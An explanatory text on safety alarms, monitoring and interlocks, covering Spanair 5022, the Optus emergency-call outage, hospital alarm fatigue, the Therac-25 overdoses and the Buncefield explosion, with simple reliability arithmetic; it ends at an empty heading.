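### Spanair flight 5022

FirstEnergy's operators could in principle have noticed that the alarms had stopped, because they normally received many. Other warnings sound so rarely that people can infer almost nothing from their silence. On August 20, 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed just after takeoff from Madrid, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps or the slats, which are similar surfaces on the front edge of the wing. The aircraft, an MD-82, had a warning for this mistake, but it did not sound, and nothing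 in the cockpit showed the crew that it was not working.

A takeoff warning stays silent on nearly every flight because crews nearly always set the wings correctly. A pilot could therefore fly for years with a broken one and never notice. To find the fault in time, a crew needs either a monitor on the warning system or a test before takeoff that makes the warning sound.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

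On September 18, 2025, calls to Triple Zero, Australia's national emergency number, failed for about 14 hours on the network of the phone company Optus. The outage affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Of 605 attempted calls, 455 did not connect.

Kerry Schott reviewed the outage for the Optus board, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed account of her findings from the trade newsletter CommsDay. Shortly after midnight, Optus's contractor Nokia took a gateway out of service to prepare for a firewall upgrade, without first diverting its calls. Ordinary calls soon took another route. But each emergency call needed a new registration, and the phone's software and the network's timers determined whether the phone found another gateway or another company's network.

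As an earlier safety measure, Optus had cut one of those timers from 600 seconds to 10 so that certain Google phones could retry failed emergency calls sooner. During the outage, the short setting appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another network.

This failure was only partly silent. An alert appeared within minutes, but Nokia's staff attributed it to the planned work. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the gateway was locked showed that more calls were failing, and the engineers missed this too.

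Optus's monitoring of emergency calls could not make up for this, because it used national totals, which hid the losses in a few states. In the affected areas, callers made an average of about 43 attempts an hour, and only about 11 connected. Repeated attempts by the same people may inflate the first number, but a count for each state would probably still have revealed the problem by morning. Telstra, which receives Triple Zero calls, had no record of calls that never reached it, and iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that it did not notice the problem either.

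As in Ohio, people outside the control room noticed the failure first. Five customers told Optus between 10:13 and 14:11 that they could not reach Triple Zero. Call center staff followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 13:31. It declared a major incident 20 minutes later and told Nokia at 14:20 to unlock the gateway, which restored service within minutes.

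Schott called it "astounding" that staff could overlook alerts because of ongoing work, when that work might be causing the alerts. She attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and discipline. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that she did not ask why the decisions had made sense to the engineers. It points out that the engineers who did the work had correctly followed a faulty procedure that three colleagues had reviewed, and that alerts are often ambiguous.

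The objection about ambiguity is fair because maintenance often sets off harmless alerts, but that is also a reason to add a check whose results stay clear during maintenance. A regular test call from each state would act as a heartbeat signal, and would have failed soon after midnight. Australian rules require phone companies to minimize non-genuine emergency calls, so the companies would probably need the regulator's agreement to make such tests routine.

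The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), sued Optus Mobile in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of the company's duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls (ACMA, 2026). The penalties could in theory reach about A$251 million, at a maximum of A$250,000 per breach. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over emergency-call failures connected with an outage in November 2023.

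## Hospital monitors and the effect of false alarms

Hospital monitors sound so often, and usually for so little reason, that nurses learn little from an alarm. This is the opposite of the problem with takeoff warnings, which sound so rarely that pilots learn little from their silence. Staff who hear many false or unimportant alarms become desensitized and respond slowly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. It differs from automation complacency, which develops when a machine has usually been right.

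A monitor in an intensive care unit picks up the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the patient's chest and tracks blood pressure, breathing and oxygen in the blood. It gives an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. It also gives technical alarms about its own condition, for example when an electrode comes off.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

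*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed count of alarms. It covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds, and the study included all 461 patients treated there that month. The researchers also stored the raw signals, so they could check afterward what a patient's heart had been doing when an alarm went off.

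The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would have heard an alarm from one of their monitors about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers examined all 12,671 alarms of six types that signal a dangerous or abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 percent were false. When pairs of the researchers judged the same 300 alarms separately, they agreed on 95 percent.

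| Alarm | What it is supposed to mean | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | The heart has stopped beating | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | The heart is quivering and not pumping | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more fast beats in a row from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Similar beats at a normal speed | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause | No beat for three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
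| Ventricular bradycardia | Very slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient accounted for 45 percent of these alarms, so the overall figure is less typical than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others would still have been false. The study cannot show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed, because the researchers examined only the moments when an alarm went off.

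Many of the true alarms were for episodes that needed no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode, there were 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms. Only 12 of those episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

### Why the monitors were wrong

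Loose or dried-out electrodes are a familiar explanation for false alarms. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, lists them among the causes. In San Francisco they were a minor cause, at least for rhythm alarms. Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9 percent of the false alarms.

Ordinary movement probably caused many of the rest. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a fast, regular disturbance that looks like a lethal heart rhythm. In one example, the disturbance appeared in six of the seven leads, which are views of the heart's signal from different combinations of electrodes. The seventh lead showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screen displayed only two leads, both of them disturbed.

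The software also failed to use all the leads. It ignores very small signals to avoid counting other electrical activity as heartbeats, but some patients' heartbeats produce signals that small in several leads. The monitor then undercounts heartbeats and may report that the heart has stopped (asystole). The patient with 45 percent of the alarms had this problem. In 91 percent of the false asystole alarms that the researchers checked for visible heartbeats, they found them in at least one lead.

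Monitor settings also caused false alarms. The monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers, but nurses had to turn it on, and they had done so for only a third of those patients. Without it, the software could mistake the pacemaker's beats for an abnormal rhythm.

Another patient had ongoing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with a heart rate of about 130 to 135. The hospital's default alarm limit was 130, and nobody changed it. Over six days, the patient's monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour. Most were correct, since the rhythm was irregular and the rate was above the limit, but the staff already knew about both.

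Some alarms no longer served a medical purpose. A third of the month's alarms were for extra heartbeats that doctors in the late 1960s believed could lead to lethal rhythms. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients taking drugs to suppress irregular beats than among those taking a placebo. The hospital had turned off the sound for these extra-heartbeat alarms, but they still appeared on the screen.

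If electrical noise continues for too long, the monitor suspends all rhythm detection, including detection of lethal rhythms, and sounds a continuous foghorn tone. In this respect it is better than the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room, which stopped without a signal. The earlier signs of trouble are easier to miss because they are silent text messages, and the units received 538,277 messages about noise that month. A message such as "Lead I Fail" is also hard to act on because it names a lead rather than the electrode the nurse has to fix, and according to Drew and colleagues few nurses know which two electrodes make up lead I.

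### The chance that an alarm is true

Better software would reduce false alarms, but rare conditions create a difficulty that even a very good monitor cannot escape. Suppose a monitor checks a patient at regular intervals. Let *p* be the probability that the dangerous condition is present at a given check, *h* the probability of an alarm if it is present (the hit rate), and *f* the probability of an alarm if it is absent (the false alarm rate). A check produces a true alarm with probability *p·h* and a false one with probability *(1 − p)·f*. The chance that an alarm is true is the true alarms' share of all alarms:

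*chance that an alarm is true = p·h ÷ (p·h + (1 − p)·f)*

A monitor might check for a condition that is present at one check in 1,000, with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In 100,000 checks, the condition is present 100 times and the monitor detects it 99 times. The other 99,900 checks, when the condition is absent, produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2 percent, are true.

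The 5 percent in this example is the share of checks with nothing wrong that still set off an alarm, while the 88.8 percent in San Francisco was the share of alarms that were false. Nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is wrong at very few checks.

Raising the hit rate to 100 percent would leave the share of alarms that are true at about 2 percent, since the monitor already detects almost every case. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about 50 percent. In general, for at least half of a sensitive monitor's alarms to be true, its false alarm rate must be no higher than the frequency of the condition.

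This requirement is severe for the rarest emergencies. In San Francisco, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during 48,173 hours of monitoring, or about one per 2,800 hours. For half of its alarms to be true, an alarm that caught every arrest could sound falsely only once in nearly four months at a continuously occupied bed. The same arithmetic applies to monitors for rare faults in aircraft, power grids or software.

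A second source of evidence can make a monitor's alarms much more reliable, but the two sources have to be independent. If the monitor in the example sounded only when two such tests agreed, each with the same error rates, about 28 percent of its alarms would be true, while the hit rate would fall only from 99 to 98 percent. In the tooth-brushing example, the breathing signal was not an independent check because the movement disturbed it too, and the monitor displayed a rate of 162 breaths a minute. The blood pressure signal, from a sensor in an artery, stayed normal and showed that the alarm was false.

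An alarm that is true 2 percent of the time can still be worth answering, because catching one cardiac arrest justifies fifty trips to the bedside if the staff have time to make them. When the same monitor is silent, the chance that the condition is present is only about 1 in 95,000, but that figure assumes that the monitor is working.

### Deaths linked to missed alarms

The Joint Commission describes a 60-year-old man who was in intensive care in 2010 after a tree branch injured his head. His heart rate climbed and his blood oxygen fell, setting off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and he was taken off life support several days later.

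Between January 2009 and June 2012 the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal. Someone had inappropriately turned off the alarm in 36 of the events, and in 25 the alarm could not be heard everywhere it was needed. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission cautions against using its data to infer how often they happen.

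The database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, contained reports of 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. That total includes deaths involving equipment malfunctions as well as slow responses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission outlines dangers of alarm fatigue*. In the same database and period, the Boston Globe found at least 216 deaths linked to alarms on patient monitors and attributed many of them to desensitized staff.

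Neither number is a reliable death toll. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, such reports cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it. Hospitals fail to report some deaths, which makes the numbers too low, and nobody has verified that the alarm played a part in every reported case, which could make them too high.

Evidence from everyday work suggests that staff still respond quickly to serious alarms when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour if the alarm was high-severity, and for about every five if it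 was low-severity. However, these are typical times, and the deaths in the US reports came from rare, very long delays. The times also measure how quickly staff confirmed alarms, not how quickly they treated patients.

Hospital staff hear far too many useless alarms, and some patients have died after staff missed a real one. It is less certain how much the useless alarms contribute to these deaths, partly because researchers, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out, have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue. Psychologists have, however, studied how people respond to false alarms in the laboratory.

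### Delays, limits and messages to nurses

Delaying an alarm for a few seconds prevents many alarms for brief, harmless events, as it does in a refinery. One analysis that Drew and colleagues cite estimated that lengthening the delay on blood oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could eliminate 70 percent of them. The analysis used stored data, so it could not show how the longer delay would affect patients.

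In the San Francisco data, a ten-second minimum before an alarm sounded would have removed 85 percent of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms, nearly all of them for episodes that needed no treatment. With a 30-second minimum, only the 12 dangerous episodes would have set off an alarm, but each of those patients would already have been in cardiac arrest for half a minute.

Hospitals can also change their default settings. After the study, the San Francisco hospital silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which rarely needs treatment. Drew and colleagues expected this to remove more than 4,000 sounds a month, only about 1 percent of the audible alarms. Another hospital had given the same alarm the highest priority so that nurses would check it each time. Drew and colleagues reasonably object that this interrupts staff for a rhythm that patients tolerate well.

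Tailoring the alarm limits to each patient would have helped the patient with 211 alarms an hour. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine recent studies of this and other remedies. In one children's unit, adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15 percent cut the number of alarms that needed no action by up to 43 percent. In another study, the number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits. The review found no large randomized trials across several hospitals, and few of the studies measured what happened to patients.

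Fewer alarms might not change how staff respond. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports on two intensive care units in Israel that trained nurses to set alarm limits, a job previously reserved for doctors. Most nurses said they had become more confident about setting limits. Observers counted any reaction to a monitor alarm as a response, even a glance toward it, and left out alarms they judged irrelevant. The response rate went from 65 to 69 percent in the children's unit and stayed at 50 percent in the adult unit.

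Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, summarizes the longest-running improvement among the recent reports, a program in a children's heart unit that reduced alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per bed per day over three and a half years. Philips reports no increase in safety events, but a single unit may have too few serious events to reveal a small increase in risk.

Another remedy, secondary notification, sends the alarm to a pager or phone that the nurse carries, and can send it on to a colleague if the nurse does not answer. This helps when nobody is close enough to hear the alarm, but it adds interruptions unless the system also filters what it sends. The evidence for this remedy is also thin. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) compared alerts about possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,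 sent at random by pager, smartphone or the electronic patient record. It had only 23 participants and measured how fast they acknowledged the alerts, their fatigue and their preferences.

In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed tailored alarm limits, remote monitoring and filtering. They concluded that these may reduce unnecessary alarms, but that their effects on safety remain uncertain. Hospitals therefore have good reason to remove alarms that nobody would ever act on, but less reason to delay or filter alarms that sometimes matter.

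US accreditation rules leave most of these choices to the hospital. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require a hospital to identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if an alarm malfunctions or nobody responds. The hospital must also have written policies on suitable settings, who may change an alarm or turn it off, and checking that alarms work and that staff can detect them. Unlike the guidance for refineries, the requirement sets no limit on the number of alarms, so a hospital with a careful policy could comply and still have a very noisy ward.

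### Alerts that depend on a phone

Outside the hospital, many people with diabetes rely on a sensor that measures their glucose continuously and sends the readings to a smartphone app, which alerts them when their blood sugar is dangerously high or low. Some insulin pumps and automated insulin dosing systems also send their alerts through a phone.

The FDA (2025) issued a safety notice on February 5 after receiving reports that users had not received or had not heard these alerts. In its news release, the FDA said that the users had thought their alerts were set up, and that missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths. These reports have the same limits as those about hospital monitors, so they do not show how common the problem is.

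The FDA identified several causes of missed alerts, all of which could occur while the glucose sensor was working perfectly. A "do not disturb" mode could block an alert, or the phone could put the app into "deep sleep" after a period without use. Connecting wireless earphones or a car's audio system could change the volume or stop the alert from arriving. An update to the phone's operating system could be incompatible with the app.

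The alert itself therefore depended on conditions that could fail, and users could not easily see when one had. A phone is quiet both when blood sugar is normal and when the alert is blocked. Users had also made some of the changes for unrelated reasons. A person who turns on "do not disturb" to stop trivial messages may not realize that it can also silence a medical alert.

The FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month, and after every software update or new accessory. It also tells them to turn off automatic updates until they confirm that the app supports the new version. This advice is sensible, but a setting that changes the day after a monthly check could block alerts for weeks, and delaying an update may also delay security fixes.

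The FDA is working with manufacturers to test phone settings continuously, which would leave patients with less to check. An app could detect that it had lost permission to send notifications, but it could not easily detect that its alert had played through earphones in another room. A daily test alert that the user had to acknowledge would check every step from the app to the user, but it would add one more interruption a day.

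## The Therac-25 and the choice between alarms and interlocks

An alarm protects people only if someone receives it, understands it and has time to act. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada. Three died from the overdose or its complications. In the best-documented cases, the machine delivered the dose in under a second, then stopped and displayed a message the operator could not interpret. An older model had the same software fault but harmed nobody, because an interlock kept its beam from turning on when the fault occurred.

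### How the machine could give an overdose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, a machine that fires a beam of electrons to destroy tumors. For shallow tumors, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the beam hits a metal target and produces X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens them out. The filter absorbs so much of the X-rays that X-ray treatment needs an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does.

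A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. If the current is set for X-rays but the target and filter are not in place, the patient receives a huge dose. Safe treatment depends on the turntable's position matching the beam's settings.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to ensure safe operation. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes a 1983 safety analysis in which AECL apparently left out programming errors. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

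### The accidents in Tyler, Texas

On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment. He was due to receive 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people.) The operator left him in the shielded treatment room and typed the prescription at a terminal outside. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what followed:

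1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, since most treatments used them, and continued to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and pressed the return key several times to get back to the command line. All of this took less than eight seconds.
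3. The software should have checked for changes throughout those eight seconds. Because of a coding error, it stopped checking after the first of several short delays. It missed the correction and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
4. A different part of the software did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. No part of the software compared the two. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

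This was a race condition, like the fault in FirstEnergy's alarm program, and it affected only operators who could edit quickly. Operators had complained that data entry took too long, so AECL made fast editing easier by letting them press return to copy values instead of retyping them.

The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He pounded on the door until she opened it. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months later, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimeter across.

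AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly told the center that an overdose was impossible, and they suggested an electrical fault. The center found none and resumed treatments on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who received an overdose to the face and died within three weeks. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained that the typing had to be fast.

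### What "Malfunction 54" left out

A sheet attached to the machine explained Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. Those errors call for different responses, since an underdosed patient may need more radiation and an overdosed patient needs a doctor. The operator's manual did not explain the codes. According to Leveson, AECL had expected to use the messages only during development.

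The operator saw an ambiguous code, and the dose reading made it more misleading by indicating an underdose. The radiation was so intense that it overwhelmed the chambers measuring the beam, which then gave a low reading.

Such messages were also common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which the staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which did not affect patients' safety. She had also been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She therefore had reason to ignore the messages (alarm fatigue) and to trust the machine (automation complacency).

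The machine could stop treatment with a "suspend", which required a complete reset, or a "pause", after which the operator could resume by pressing the "P" key, up to five times. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator pressed "P" four times while the display showed "no dose". AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. It also did not install the independent turntable sensor that a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended.

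In the second Tyler accident, the operator ran into the room this time instead of pressing "P", but the patient had already received a fatal dose, so a clearer message would not have saved him. A warning of a possible overdose in the first accident, three weeks earlier, might have saved him if it had led the center to keep the machine out of use.

### The protection that hardware gave

At the University of Chicago, fuses and circuit breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions were triggering the same software error that had caused those accidents. Leveson and Turner call the error just a nuisance on the Therac-20, because independent circuits kept the beam off. These interlocks protected patients from a fault that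 nobody knew about, but they also helped hide it, since staff could replace a fuse without learning why it had blown.

Correcting the error behind the Tyler accidents would not have made the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because of a different error. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass through a setup routine. The counter could hold only values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, with the turntable in a third position used to align the patient under an ordinary light.

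By then, AECL had agreed to add hardware protection but had not installed it. Its quality assurance manager said that the planned changes would have prevented the Yakima accident. The changes included a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse, without relying on the software. AECL also added an independent position sensor and a hardware interlock for the turntable. The US Food and Drug Administration pressed AECL to make all dose malfunctions suspend treatment and to write clearer messages.

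Thirty years after the last accident, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still trusted software enough to eliminate hardware protection. Hardware interlocks do not fully solve software problems either, because they can guard only against conditions their designers thought of. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody planned for.

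### When to use an alarm and when to use an interlock

Bainbridge's advice was to automate the response when a failure leaves only seconds to act. Two other considerations matter as well.

| Consideration | Favors an alarm | Favors an interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes or more | Seconds or less |
| Cost of a wrong stop | High, or stopping is itself dangerous | Low |
| Clarity of the condition | Someone has to interpret the evidence | A sensor can measure it directly |

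An interlock suited the Therac-25 because the overdose took less than a second, a wrong stop would usually have caused only a delay, and a sensor could measure the turntable's position. By contrast, most of the rhythm alarms from a hospital heart monitor may be false. A machine that automatically gave an electric shock after each one would harm patients, so a nurse has to look first.

The cost of a wrong stop can be weighed against the harm of carrying on. Let *q* be the probability that a danger signal is true, *H* the harm if the machine carries on when it is true, and *C* the cost of stopping when it is false. If nobody has time to investigate, stopping is the better choice when:

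*q·H > (1 − q)·C*

Even if only 2 percent of the signals are true, stopping is better as long as missing a true signal does more than 49 times as much harm as stopping unnecessarily. A radiotherapy overdose easily meets that condition.

When there is time to investigate, a person can often do better than an automatic stop by recognizing false signals. But *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), a consultancy's paper on process plants, counts a person's response as a safeguard only if the alarm is clear, the action is practical, and the person has time to finish it without ending up in danger. The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" message was not clear. At the Toledo refinery, the response to the fuel gas drum's alarm put workers in danger by sending them to the drum.

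### How often each one fails

An interlock can be broken for months without anyone knowing, because it does nothing until a dangerous condition arises. Engineers therefore test interlocks periodically. Suppose that dangerous faults that give no signal occur at an average rate of *λ* per year, and that engineers test the interlock every *T* years. When *λT* is small, it is roughly the probability of a fault during one interval. The fault is equally likely to occur early or late, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the interlock will fail when needed is therefore:

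*probability of failure ≈ λT/2*

With 0.02 such faults a year and yearly tests, this is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0008. The formula assumes that each test finds any fault, that technicians repair it immediately, and that the test leaves the interlock working.

A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives an ordinary control system a failure probability of 0.1 for rough assessments. An alarm that runs through such a system can hardly be more reliable, because it doesn't help when the system fails or when the operator misses it or responds wrongly. If a tank comes close to overflowing once a year, an alarm with a failure probability of 0.1 would let it overflow about once in 10 years, and the interlock about once in 100. In an alarm flood, operators' failure probability would be far higher than 0.1.

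A plant with both safeguards might seem to have a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. This is correct only if the two fail independently. If they share a sensor that fails with probability *s*, and *a* and *b* are the failure probabilities of the remaining parts of the alarm and the interlock, then:

*probability that both fail = s + (1 − s)·a·b*

Suppose the sensor accounts for 0.006 of the interlock's 0.01 probability of failure. The probability that both safeguards fail is then about 0.0064, more than six times the result of multiplying their separate probabilities. The tank would overflow about once in 160 years instead of once in 1,000. Improving the operator's response would barely help, because the operator gets no alarm when the sensor fails.

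British guidance from the Process Safety Leadership Group, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, applies this reasoning to safeguards within a control system. A plant may count two such safeguards separately only if they have different sensors and different final elements, such as valves, because these parts usually cause the most failures. The guidance also treats people as a possible shared cause of failure. For example, if an operator's mistake starts the problem, the plant should not assume that the same operator will respond correctly to the alarm.

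### Buncefield

The group wrote that guidance after a fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, exploded on December 11, 2005. Gasoline had overflowed from a tank that had a gauge with alarms and a separate interlock. According to *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in Britain, both had failed without a signal.

Tank 912 had been filling since the previous evening. At 3:05 a.m. its gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising. The tank had three alarms for high levels, but all three used this gauge, so none could sound. Multiplying the alarms' failure probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would have greatly overestimated the protection.

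The interlock was a switch near the top of the tank that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded an alarm. It did not rely on the gauge, but it was not working either. Technicians tested it by raising a lever, which then had to return to horizontal. If the lever dropped below horizontal, it disabled the switch. The manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever in place, but the installers apparently thought it was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Staff tested the switch periodically, but after a test the lever could be left in the disabled position or fall into it. More frequent testing, which gives a better result in the formula, would have created more opportunities for this.

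The tank overflowed at 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. At the pipeline's flow rate of 550 cubic meters an hour, about 1.4 million liters had entered the tank while the display showed no change. A supervisor who compared the displayed level with the amount delivered could have noticed the problem, but the supervisors relied on alarms to control filling, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. They also had no direct reading of that pipeline's flow. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. Such an alarm would have revealed the stuck gauge.

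More than 250,000 liters of gasoline escaped before the vapor exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighboring industrial estate was quiet.

The gauge and the switch were physically separate, but weaknesses in maintenance affected both. The same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge's failings made the depot rely more on the switch, which was itself frequently inoperable. A calculation that assumed the two were independent would not have accounted for these connections.

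### The case against interlocks

Interlocks can stop a machine when nothing is wrong, and a wrong stop can be expensive. Designers can reduce both wrong stops and missed dangers by using several sensors. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 percent chance of missing a danger and a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting one. If any one sensor can stop the machine, misses become extremely rare, but the chance of a wrong stop rises to about 3 percent. If two of the three must agree, both chances fall to about 0.03 percent. As with alarms, this works only if the sensors fail independently. Each extra sensor also needs maintenance.

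People are also tempted to bypass interlocks that get in their way, as with the safety doors on the bottle-trimming machine. The Therac-25's manufacturer provided a bypass, the "P" key, for convenience. At Buncefield, the pressure to keep operating had a similar effect. Tank 911, which was in heavy use, operated for at least nine months without a working high-level switch, and Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months in 2004 while its switch was broken.

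Technicians sometimes have to bypass interlocks to test or repair them. But a bypass removes a condition that safety depends on, so operators need to know about it as they would about a failed sensor. A bypass that expires after a set time and stays visible on the main display is less likely to be left in place after the work is done. The switch at Buncefield had neither safeguard. A lever in the wrong position disabled it indefinitely, and nothing in the control room showed this.

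The most serious objection to interlocks is that they can take away a person's authority in a situation the designer did not foresee. At Three Mile Island, an interlock that kept operators from cutting back the emergency pumps would have limited the damage, because the reactor needed the water. But in the 737 MAX accidents, the pilots needed to overrule MCAS when it wrongly pushed the nose down.

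The case for an interlock without an override is much stronger for a radiotherapy machine than for an aircraft, because the radiotherapy machine has a safe state that it can reach automatically. It can stop safely because a patient can nearly always wait for the rest of a treatment. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a wrong automatic action may leave the pilots with less time and height to recover.

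An interlock can also restrain the automation while leaving the person in control. Boeing's revised software blocks MCAS when the two vanes disagree, and the pilots can continue to fly by hand. Automatic blocks on AI agents work similarly, preventing the agent from taking certain actions that the person can still take.

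## Experiments on imperfect alarms and on showing what automation relies on

An accident report can show that one crew missed a failure, but not how many other crews would have caught it. To study that, psychologists put people in simulators, make the automation fail on purpose and count how often they notice. These experiments support the idea that people check automation less when it performs consistently and respond slowly to an alarm that is often false. Several also tested, as a remedy, a display that continuously shows the automation's confidence level or how close it is to its limits. The display helped in most of these tests, but not when rain interrupted a car's radar.

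### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

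After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures. The constant condition included a poor routine as well as a good one, which suggests that people check a machine less when it behaves predictably, even if it is not very good. The officers on the Royal Majesty may also have checked less once their GPS position jumped about less often.

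When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The lapses therefore came from dividing attention among several tasks, not from an inability to watch a screen for half an hour. Bainbridge had emphasized more how attention fades when little happens.

Dividing attention in this way can be reasonable. Suppose an operator glances at a gauge for 2 seconds every minute, and a failure stays visible for 10 seconds. The operator sees the failure only if it starts during a glance or in the 10 seconds before one, which is 12 seconds out of every 60. They therefore miss 80 percent of such failures, and would still miss 60 percent if they looked twice as often. If the machine rarely fails, looking more than once a minute may not be justified, so it can be unfair to call the operator complacent for missing a failure.

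### Compliance and reliance

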